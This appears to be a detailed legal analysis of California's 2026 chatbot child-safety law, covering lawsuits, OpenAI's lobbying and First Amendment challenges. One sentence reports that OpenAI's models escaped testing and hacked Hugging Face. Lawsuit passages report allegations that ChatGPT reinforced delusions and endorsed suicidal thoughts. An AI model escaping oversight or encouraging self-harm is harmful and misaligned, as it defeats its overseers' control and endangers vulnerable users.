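| Attorney's fees | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Usually no |

SB 243 is more useful than Adam's Law when an injury is real but hard to value in money. If a court found three violations and $200 in actual damages, the plaintiff would receive $3,000 under SB 243, which sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, a purely financial loss of $200 would not support a claim. But from January 2027, SB 243 will no longer contain its special duties toward minors, so the minimum will mostly matter for failures in the suicide protocol.

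Families can also sue under other laws over matters that Adam's Law leaves to prosecutors. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action that a mother and her two children filed in federal court in October over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data.

Prosecutors can also sometimes sue chatbot companies without relying on a chatbot law. Eight state attorneys general, none of them from California, sued OpenAI separately on October 14, 2026. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. According to Bernard and Hendrix, Florida brought a similar suit in June.

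### Where the Raine and Garcia cases stand

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025. Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents them, calls it the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company. Adam's Law cannot apply to the case because the events happened more than two years before the law's main duties begin.

The case is now part of a larger group. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but each family keeps its own claim. The plaintiffs include adults as well as children. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed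 suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In July, plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect at least 50, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Public reports give no trial date for the Raine case and mention no ruling yet on whether its claims can go to a jury.

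KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) tells the story of one of the newer plaintiffs, Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026. His suit shows one advantage of ordinary injury claims, which is that families outside California can bring them. Adam's Law regulates chatbots available to users in California, so a child in Lebanon probably could not rely on it.

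A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has called it a "software based service" in its filings, and strict product liability generally does not apply to services. National Law Review seems to overstate the issue's importance when it argues that a ruling for OpenAI on this point would be "dispositive". In coordinated California cases against social media companies, a judge rejected the product liability claims in October 2023 but let negligence claims proceed, according to the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024). Under a similar ruling, the families would lose a claim that does not require proof of carelessness, but their cases would continue.

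In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025, the judge rejected the company's free speech defense at an early stage of the case and allowed product liability claims to proceed. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features. The case settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Families in California can cite the decision, but it does not bind Judge Schulman.

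### Using Adam's Law to prove negligence

A family can also use a broken statute as evidence in a negligence case. Under a California rule often called negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury.
4. The injured person belongs to the group that the statute protects.

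Suppose an operator determines that a 15-year-old is in imminent danger of self-harm but neither alerts a parent nor offers a direct connection to a crisis line. The child is then seriously injured. The operator has broken a rule meant to protect children from self-harm, so the only real dispute is whether the violation caused the injury. The operator could argue that the child would have ignored the crisis line. It could also try to rebut the presumption of negligence by showing that it did what a careful company trying to obey the law would have done.

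Plaintiffs already use this approach with older laws. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a legal blog post, identifies four suits that rely on California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. It can be hard to prove that a company acted deliberately through its software. Many duties in Adam's Law do not depend on intent, so they should be easier for later plaintiffs to use.

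The presumption would help families most when a company breaks a fixed rule, such as the one-hour session limit. It would add little where the law requires only "reasonable measures", because a family that proves the measures were unreasonable has already almost proved negligence.

Families might also use negligence per se to sue over breaches of duties they cannot enforce directly, such as age assurance. An operator would object that the Legislature left those duties to prosecutors, but Adam's Law rules out private claims only under the Unfair Competition Law. The California Consumer Privacy Act, by contrast, bars the use of its provisions as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. The narrower wording in Adam's Law favors families, though courts would have to decide.

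An operator that followed every rule could also tell a jury, in its own defense, that it met the standard the Legislature set. Compliance would be useful evidence but probably not a complete defense, because the law preserves duties under other law.

### Whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory comment on a social network, the injured person can generally sue the user but not the network. The protection also overrides inconsistent state laws, so an operator could raise it as a defense in lawsuits brought by prosecutors as well as families.

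National Law Review expects AI companies to claim Section 230 protection. They could argue that a chatbot rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request. The families have a strong argument that the company's own system, not another person, wrote what the chatbot sent to the child, and that Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create.

Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 protection than chatbot companies do, since users write most of what appears on their platforms, but they have lost important rulings. Judge Carolyn Kuhl's *Opinion and Order* (2024) confirmed that young users in the California cases had viable injury claims, as long as they did not seek compensation for the publication of other people's content. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California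 judge again rejected the Section 230 defense in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. In March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

Much of Adam's Law should be fairly safe from Section 230, because it regulates how the operator designs its service, such as time limits, notifications and memory settings, and what the chatbot itself tells a child.

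The defense is more plausible for role-play apps where users create the characters. Suppose a user creates a jealous boyfriend character and instructs it to tell people not to leave, and it later says this to a 14-year-old. The operator could argue that the harmful idea came from the character's creator. The family would answer that the operator's model wrote the messages and the operator chose to let a child talk to the character.

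## How OpenAI, Pinterest and other companies responded

OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law on August 31, 2026, shortly before the Legislature passed it. A year earlier, the company had argued against regulating AI state by state. Adam Raine's parents, who are suing OpenAI over his death, also supported the bill. In a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, they called it "a serious and much needed step forward".

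### OpenAI's change of position

In 2025 OpenAI argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and make compliance too burdensome, according to Forlini. Some Republicans in Congress and the Trump White House wanted a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, responded in a LinkedIn post that the company supported "the goal of a strong, national approach" and would "take direction from Congress" on how to achieve it. He did not endorse a moratorium, but Forlini thinks the post strongly suggested that OpenAI favored one.

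Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed state AI laws. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donations are weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than Lehane's post.

Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and vetoed the stricter AB 1064 the same day. OpenAI praised him for signing SB 243, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Within 24 hours, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults as the company extended its age checks. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, responded in a press release from her office titled *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). In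 the statement itself, however, she blamed the technology industry as a whole for the veto.

The erotica plan gave OpenAI a business reason to support age checks. A company that can tell adults from children can offer adults a less restricted product, which Adam's Law allows.

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced their ballot measure on children and chatbots. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Lehane said that building trust was essential to "the societal license to be able to operate". OpenAI already faced several lawsuits, four of which claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide.

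OpenAI then turned to SB 1119, and Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's three authors. On August 18, a day after legislators rewrote much of the bill, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's letter of support to Newsom (OpenAI, 2026) is dated August 28, which LegiScan lists as the date of the last amendments. Three days later, O'Leary (2026) made the endorsement public in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*.

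### What OpenAI endorsed

The letter and O'Leary's post list the same seven provisions that OpenAI supports: determining users' ages, addressing risks before release, independent audits, protection from harmful content, tools for parents, links to crisis support, and limits on targeted advertising and the use of personal information.

Neither list includes the default time limits or a harmed child's right to sue, but OpenAI does not criticize these provisions in either document. It expects "continued study and collaboration" to help improve key parts of the law, so it may ask the Legislature for changes later.

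In the letter, OpenAI calls memory "integral" to a safe product for teenagers, saying it helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently, recognize worrying patterns and support learning over time. The safety argument is weak because the law's limits on memory already exempt information needed to keep a child safe.

OpenAI's argument that memory helps with learning is better. Without memory, a student who returns to a history project after a week would have to explain it again, although a saved list of preferences could reduce how much they have to repeat. OpenAI gives no test results for either benefit. It also does not discuss the main objection to memory, which is that it helps a chatbot feel like a friend.

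OpenAI reports that in a typical week, nearly nine in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users use it to study, look things up, build skills or get work done. This is a good reason to keep the tool available to them, but the figure does not show how many also confide in it. A student who asks about both geometry and loneliness would be counted in the nine in ten, and Adam Raine also started by using ChatGPT for homework.

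### What is known about the negotiations

Participants have said little about the talks. A source told Forlini that there were "moments of intense negotiation" but could not disclose which points were most contentious. OpenAI said its role was to educate policymakers about how current models work and how chatbots differ from social media, which keeps people scrolling.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it spreads responsibility for the amendments. The spokesperson did not name Character.AI, Snap or xAI, which all offer chatbots that people use for companionship, though they may have taken part in other ways.

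Altman also tried to speak with Newsom in the last week of August, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relied on Politico's reporting. That Friday, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. OpenAI would not comment on the record about Altman's efforts, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. The timing suggests a connection, but the amendment may have had nothing to do with Altman, since trade associations had been asking for less liability for months.

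The evidence of influence is stronger for memory. The June version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed still included the 48-hour deletion rule. In August, legislators dropped that rule and relaxed the memory default for users aged 16 and 17. In its August 28 letter, OpenAI credited policymakers with trying to preserve "responsible uses of memory". The final text was closer to what OpenAI wanted, though the letter does not show who proposed the change.

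OpenAI may not have gotten everything it wanted. In its letter, OpenAI discussed teenagers aged 13 to 17 as one group, but the relaxed memory rule covers only the older ones, and the time limits apply to all of them.

Anthropic's main concession was probably the narrower definition of "operator", which exempts adults-only services from most of the law's duties. Google's part is less clear. In September, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that the company was helping to write state laws while seeking loopholes. Adam's Law has no exemption for search engines or general assistants, so if Google sought one in California, it failed.

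Companies also lobbied through trade associations. In an April letter, the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that some duties in the bill applied to "users", which the bill did not define, and so might cover adults. The June version still had this problem. For example, it required operators to prevent a chatbot from trying to treat "a user's" health. The enacted rule on treatment protects only children, unless an operator chooses to protect everyone instead of determining ages.

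Wicks said that she and the other authors "held the line on the essential safeguards". That is fair for the time limits, the audits and the existence of a right to sue, but less so for the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, which legislators added on August 17 and removed 11 days later.

### Why OpenAI may have changed its position

Some of OpenAI's actions suggest it has come to accept binding rules. In September 2026 it was backing SB 1119 and three other California AI bills and asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The other three bills covered independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors and screening against biological threats.

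OpenAI had also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, the state's 2025 safety law for the most advanced AI models. It made the request after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had originally opposed the law.

But in April OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophes caused by AI, Fortune (2026) reported. The bill would shield developers of the most advanced models if their AI killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

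OpenAI's support for SB 1119 also became public only after legislators had removed punitive damages and the general duty. This favors the less generous explanation that OpenAI expected some law to pass and wanted to influence what it required. The ballot measure fits this too, because OpenAI helped write the framework that SB 1119 later built on. So does the overlap between the law and OpenAI's existing rules for its models, which already prohibit romantic engagement with users under 18, encouragement of emotional dependence, and claims that ChatGPT is human or sentient. A law that requires the same of competitors puts relatively little burden on OpenAI.

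OpenAI may also want one standard that other states copy. Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism", according to Gizmodo. The aim is for enough states to pass similar laws that companies face something close to a single national system. O'Leary wrote on LinkedIn that SB 1119 "will set the standard for AI youth safety moving forward". California was a natural place to start. Tech Policy Press described intense lobbying over AB 1064 and SB 243 in 2025, when some groups already hoped the state would produce model legislation.

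This explanation has the best evidence because it comes from OpenAI's own executives. It also makes the change look less abrupt, since the company wanted one set of rules for the whole country in both years. It first looked to Congress for them, then began working through the states as well. The strategy doesn't explain why OpenAI supported this particular bill, but the company's influence over the text might.

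The lawsuits probably influenced OpenAI as well, though most of the evidence is timing. OpenAI announced parental controls soon after the Raines sued, and Lehane made his remark about trust when several families were already in court. But endorsing Adam's Law does not end any of those cases, and the law gives future plaintiffs an additional claim, though OpenAI could benefit in later cases by showing a jury that it followed a detailed standard. The lawsuits therefore seem to explain the changes to ChatGPT better than they explain the endorsement.

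### Pinterest's statement

Pinterest endorsed the law on September 10, the day Newsom signed it. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, called Adam's Law "a smart step" (Rijo, 2026, *Pinterest rules out companion AI as California enacts Adam's Law*). The company also said it does not build AI to mimic human relationships or design products to keep young people emotionally tethered to a machine.

In the statement, Pinterest listed restrictions it already had and announced no product changes. Only adults can use its conversational tool, Pinterest Assistant. Accounts for users under 16 are private, and teenagers have limited social features.

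Supporting the law therefore demanded little of Pinterest, and it may have been good publicity. Ready warned about companion chatbots in "widely used social media platforms" without naming any. Meta and Snap, which compete with Pinterest for advertisers, both have chatbots in their social apps.

Pinterest defines companion chatbots by their purpose, as products "built to" simulate friendship, romance or emotional dependence, but the legal definition depends on what a system can do. Pinterest Assistant probably meets part of the legal definition because it converses in ordinary language. Its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations is more doubtful.

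Pinterest's assistant is probably outside the law if it discusses only products and project ideas. Pinterest would have more difficulty arguing this if the assistant can also discuss a user's breakup and return to the subject a week later. The company says the assistant redirects harmful or inappropriate conversations, which would not include a friendly chat about loneliness.

The same test would apply to Ask Pinterest, an experimental app that the company unveiled in June 2026 (ChatAI, *Pinterest Introduces Ask Pinterest and New AI Tools for Advertisers*, 2026). A third product, an assistant for advertisers, seems much less likely to be covered by SB 1119 because it helps businesses with their work.

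Even if Pinterest Assistant counts as a companion chatbot, Pinterest would have to do little under the law beyond age assurance, because its policy allows only adults to use the assistant.

### How existing protections compare with the law

OpenAI has published the most detailed description of a product for teenagers similar to what Adam's Law requires. The table compares ChatGPT for Teens, as of August 2026, with four of the law's requirements.

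| Demand | What Adam's Law requires | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | What compliance would still involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | From January 2027, use the device's age signal first, then another method if the signal does not establish the user's age | Users enter the teen version automatically if OpenAI estimates that they are under 18 or they give an age from 13 to 17 | Using the age signal, and separating users under 16 from those aged 16 and 17 |
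| Parental controls | From July 2027, let a linked parent change each default setting and block a child under 16 | Linked parents can manage key settings and receive some safety alerts, but teenagers can unlink their accounts | Making sure that parents can block younger children and that unlinking does not remove the default limits |
| Time limits | From July 2027, one hour per session and two hours per day by default | Quiet Hours, Study Hours and break reminders | Applying both limits to every child unless a parent changes them |
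| Memory off by default | From July 2027, required for users under 16; operators with effective guardrails may leave memory on at 16 and 17 | OpenAI treats memory as part of the teen version; parents can turn it off | Turning it off by default for users under 16, and having guardrails if it stays on for older teenagers |

OpenAI presents its age estimates, parental controls and time features as already working. The first two are much closer to what the law requires than the time features. Quiet Hours, for example, limit when a teenager can use ChatGPT, but a teenager could still spend four hours on it in an afternoon.

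Independent tests cover only some of these features. The Youth AI Safety Institute found the alerts to parents unreliable. It registered its test accounts as belonging to teenagers, so it did not test whether OpenAI would recognize a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20. To find out, outsiders would need to have teenagers use accounts that give a false age.

Meta's measures are harder to compare because the available descriptions are older. In September 2025 the company said it was blocking its chatbots from talking with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance, and directing the teenagers to expert resources. It already offered parental controls on teen accounts. These steps overlap with the law's rules on crisis referrals and romantic interest, but blocking a subject does not limit how long a child can chat about other things or what the chatbot remembers.

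The announcement also does not show how well the blocks worked, and Meta AI was among the chatbots that Common Sense Media found less reliable in long conversations.

In 2025, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18. Anthropic did not allow users under 18 as of September 2026. Of the four demands in the table, only age assurance applies to companies that exclude children, so the main question is whether they can keep children out.

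Excluding children may become more attractive as the July 2027 deadline approaches, particularly to small companies that earn little from teenage users. If many companies excluded children, the result would resemble the ban on minors' use that Newsom feared when he vetoed AB 1064.

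## The First Amendment objections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to forbid or require speech. Many rules in Adam's Law concern what a chatbot may tell a child, so an operator or trade association could ask a federal court to block them, possibly before they take effect.

### What FIRE argues

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argues in *Same old playbook, new target* that a state that restricts a chatbot's replies restricts its developer and user, even though software writes the specific answer. FIRE agrees that a machine has no rights, but says the rights belong to the developer, who makes expressive choices in designing the chatbot, and to the user, who chooses words to communicate ideas or seek information.

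The group applied this argument to bills in three states. A New York bill would make every user verify their age and would fine providers for "misleading" or "harmful" replies that lead to harm. A Minnesota bill would bar anyone under 18 from "recreational" chatbots. The group said the limits on "rewarding" chat features in California's SB 243 left developers to guess what speech was prohibited. The version of SB 243 now in force contains no such limits.

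FIRE did not mention SB 1119 there and does not appear to have published a separate statement on the bill. More generally, though, it objects to "blanket age verification, rigid time limits, and mandated lockouts on use". Adam's Law contains milder versions of these, since operators can avoid age checks and parents can change the time limits.

The free speech case against Adam's Law consists of four claims: the output rules restrict speech because of its content, age checks burden adults who want to stay anonymous, some terms are too vague, and the required policies and notices force companies to speak.

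### How courts test a speech law

A court first asks whether a law affects protected expression. If it does, the court asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. For example, a ban on using loudspeakers to criticize the mayor is content-based, while a ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral.

Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, and most fail it because the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which many survive. Under that test, the state needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

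Challenging an entire law is harder than challenging its effect on one company. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court held that anyone challenging an entire law must work out everything it covers, then show that its unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its lawful ones. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, failed this test in March 2026 when it tried to block all of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's privacy and safety online. Judge Smith (2026) explained in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, writing for the federal appeals court that covers California, the Ninth Circuit, that the association had concentrated on companies that publish content and had not dealt with the ride-hailing, ticketing and payment services that the Code might also cover.

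### Rules on what a chatbot may say

The most useful precedent for a challenger is Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that children have significant free speech rights and that a state cannot create a new category of forbidden speech just because the audience is young. California lost under strict scrutiny partly because its studies did not prove that the games caused minors to act aggressively.

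The rules in Adam's Law on praise, romantic interest and claims of consciousness all depend on what the chatbot says. If chatbot output is protected speech, a court would almost certainly treat these rules as content-based. California would then have to show that excessive praise from a chatbot, for example, does serious harm to children that a narrower rule could not prevent. The law requires only "reasonable measures", which reduces the burden on operators but does not make the rules content-neutral.

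Other items on the list are less vulnerable to challenge. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity or child sexual abuse material, and pressure to buy gifts is probably commercial speech, which receives less protection.

The rule against encouraging self-harm might not survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court struck down a state ban on encouraging suicide, though it upheld the ban on assisting suicide. The victims in that case were adults, and a rule that protects only children has a stronger justification.

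The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the list in July 2026 as covering "abhorrent content" that would probably expose a human adult to liability for saying it to a child. That is a good defense of the sexual content rules, but an adult breaks no law by calling a child a genius or urging the child to come to them whenever they are sad. Legislators added the rule on emotional support in August, after the committee wrote its defense.

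### Whether chatbot output is speech

California's lawyers could try to avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made this argument in the same analysis. It first cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that AI has no more First Amendment rights than a toaster, but that restrictions on AI might violate people's rights. FIRE would accept both points. The disagreement is over how much of a chatbot's output counts as a person's speech.

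The committee's answer relied on Moody, in which the majority generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects social media companies' decisions about which posts to show, even when an algorithm implements them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that this protection may weaken as AI acts more independently. An algorithm's output expresses people's choice when it applies a rule they chose, but it is less clear that any person made an expressive choice when a company leaves the judgment to a large language model. The committee considered the protection for chatbots to be on the weaker side, because developers train them on examples and cannot fully predict their answers.

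This argument works better for some outputs than for others. If the chatbot made by Marigold, the hypothetical company, unexpectedly tells a child that it feels lonely, nobody chose that message. But if Marigold's staff instruct the chatbot to praise every poem warmly, the praise carries out a human decision. There is also some tension in California's position, because the state would be arguing that operators do not really choose what their chatbots say while defending a law that requires them to control it.

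The argument is weakest on users' rights. The committee acknowledged that children have a right to information, but doubted that courts would extend it to machine-generated text meant to keep them engaged. It quoted the law professor Eugene Volokh and two co-authors, who wrote that AI programs have "no self to express" and warned that lines based on the level of human involvement would be murky. It did not mention their article's main conclusion, which favors FIRE. They think the First Amendment should generally protect AI output, above all because users have a right to listen and to speak.

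The best-known ruling on this question is the May 2025 decision that let Garcia v. Character Technologies proceed despite the company's free speech defense. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before the court returned to the question. The committee cited a news story whose headline overstated this as a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect chatbots.

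### Rules on how the product works

Garcia also supports the view that chatbot rules regulate a product's design, since the judge allowed product liability claims over specific features. This view fits the default settings in Adam's Law well. The one-hour limit, for example, applies whatever a child is discussing, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The design view does not fit the rule on praise, because someone has to read the praise to judge whether it is excessive.

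The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), an earlier case with the same name, shows that default settings can be vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. It concerned SB 976, California's law on addictive social media features. The court refused to block the law's limits on personalized feeds, because NetChoice had not shown that enough of those feeds were expressive, and it left in place a default that keeps minors' accounts private. But it found that a default hiding the number of "likes" on a post probably violated the First Amendment. Hiding a like count withholds information from the viewer, whereas a time limit or a memory setting does not suppress any particular message.

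The bill's rules on push notifications are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In December 2024, a federal trial judge blocked SB 976's limits on the hours when platforms could send notifications to minors.

A challenger could also use Brown against the time limits. In that case, the Court objected to laws that keep speech from children unless their parents approve, because such laws impose the government's judgment and give parents only a veto. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account would similarly lose access to a chatbot after two hours. California could answer that the teenager can return the next day and find the same information elsewhere in the meantime.

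### Age checks and anonymous adults

Adults who must prove their age may be unable to use a chatbot anonymously, even if no one steals their data. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and wrote that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification".

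That sentence helps California, but the Texas law restricted material that is obscene for minors, which they have no right to see. They do have a right to most of what a chatbot tells them. Critics feared that courts would extend the ruling anyway. In a June 2026 post collected in Masnick and Gellis's *netchoice*, Mike Masnick argued that this was already happening, citing an appeals court decision that month in favor of an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media.

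The Design Code ruling is a closer match. The Code requires a business to estimate children's ages or give every user the privacy protections meant for children. The trial court had blocked this rule, but Smith lifted the block and sent the question back for more evidence. One reason was that a business could avoid estimating ages and still publish whatever it liked.

Adam's Law offers a similar choice, but an operator that skips age checks must apply the rules on chatbot behavior to everyone, which limits what it can say to adults. A challenger could compare this to the law the Supreme Court rejected in Butler v. Michigan (1957), which limited adults to books suitable for children.

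The claim is weaker for app users than for browser users, because app users don't have to take any further step to provide an age signal, while browser users may have to submit a face scan or identification.

The Ninth Circuit held in 2025 that it was too early to challenge SB 976's age checks, partly because companies might be able to check ages in the background. That reasoning may no longer apply once the Attorney General finishes the age rules, which Eichen and Leong expected by the end of 2026. A successful challenge to those rules would also leave chatbot operators unsure how to check the ages of browser users.

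### Vague terms

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. Courts are stricter about this when a law affects speech.

In the March 2026 ruling, Smith kept the block on the Design Code's limits on using children's data and on manipulative design. Some of these rules prohibited practices "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, a phrase that could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. A business with millions of young users could break them by harming a single child. The rules applied only if the business knew or had reason to know of the harm, but this did not make them clearer, because the harm itself was undefined.

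Adam's Law avoids the worst of these problems. Emotional harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable for a "reasonable child", which is a more objective test than harm to any one child. The data rules depend on whether a use is necessary for purposes such as providing the service, while the Design Code judged some uses by children's "best interests", a standard the court also found too vague. The ban on dark patterns is also narrower, because it protects the controls the law requires and does not require proof of detriment.

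The term "excessive praise" is harder to defend. California can point to the 2025 ruling, in which the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that "addictive feed" was pejorative and lacked a standard. But SB 976 defines an addictive feed by how it selects posts, while Adam's Law does not define excessive praise or explain when praise is "disproportionate to the context".

If a child who has failed math all year finally gets a C and the chatbot calls it a triumph, one prosecutor might see encouragement and another flattery. The maximum penalty for a negligent violation is twice the Design Code's. The reasonable-measures requirement would protect an operator from a penalty over a few borderline replies, but the operator would still have to decide what to train its chatbot not to say.

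### Required policies, notices and advertising limits

The risk assessment is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than any other document that Adam's Law requires. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against a Design Code rule that made businesses report on risks to children, including the risk of seeing harmful content, and reduce those risks. The court held that the rule forced businesses to express opinions about content. It ruled this way even though the reports would have been confidential and gone only to the Attorney General.

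Adam's Law also requires operators to identify and reduce risks to children, and an operator can hardly assess emotional harm without judging what its chatbot says. But the operator would be judging its own product, while much of the content at issue under the Design Code came from other people. A court could reasonably see the assessment as closer to ordinary product testing.

Operators must also publish a child safety policy. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the same appeals court blocked a California rule that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Describing time limits and crisis procedures is less politically charged than reporting on those categories, but explaining how an operator prevents forbidden replies is more open to challenge.

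The notice that a chatbot is an AI looks much safer. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), which generally lets a state require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that prevents consumers from being misled. Few people would dispute that a chatbot is an AI.

Health warnings are more contentious. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a lawsuit on November 13 over a New York law requiring social media warnings. NetChoice says the law makes websites deliver the state's message. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* noted that a court had blocked a similar Colorado measure. In October, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reported a challenge to California's own social media warning law, AB 56. If these challenges succeed, they would be a greater threat to SB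 243's notice that chatbots may not suit some minors than to the AI notice in Adam's Law, because suitability is a matter of opinion.

The advertising limits fall under the rules for commercial speech. A state may ban misleading advertising, but it needs a substantial interest and a carefully designed law to restrict accurate advertising. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the March version of the bill met this test, because an advertisement in a conversation can feel like a friend's recommendation. The enacted limits are looser, so they should be easier to defend.

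### The strongest and weakest provisions

The table gives the likely position under the precedents as of December 2026.

| Provision | Likely test | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene and child sexual abuse material | No heightened test for unprotected material | Very strong |
| AI notice | Relaxed test for factual disclosures | Strong |
| Advertising limits | Commercial speech test | Strong |
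| Time limits and memory settings | Intermediate scrutiny | Fairly strong; weaker for older teenagers with no linked parent |
| Age assurance | Probably intermediate scrutiny | Fairly strong for apps; less certain for browsers |
| Risk assessment and child safety policy | Depends on how far they require opinions about content | Uncertain |
| Encouraging self-harm | Strict scrutiny if output is speech | Uncertain, but the state's interest is at its strongest |
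| Claims of emotion and reliance on the chatbot for support | Strict scrutiny if output is speech | Weak |
| Excessive praise | Strict scrutiny if output is speech, plus the vagueness test | Weakest |

The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, contains a severability clause, under which the rest of the act survives if a court strikes down one part or one application. The forbidden behaviors are listed separately, so a court could remove the rule on praise and leave the rule on self-harm. It could also stop California from applying the output rules to adults but let it apply them to children.

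Age assurance would be harder to remove because most of the law's duties depend on an age determination under section 21811. A court that struck down that section would have to decide whether those duties could still apply. Section 21818, which provides that the law does not require an operator to violate federal law, would probably not help, because the First Amendment restrains the state and an operator does not violate it by obeying a state law.

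### Court challenges so far

As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a First Amendment lawsuit against Adam's Law or any similar chatbot statute, or of a court ruling on such a law, though a recent filing may have been missed. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reported that Padilla himself raised possible constitutional problems during the debate on SB 243.

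In November, NetChoice sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law on children's online activity (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). It sued over the Design Code before that law took effect, so it could do the same with the parts of Adam's Law that begin in July 2027.

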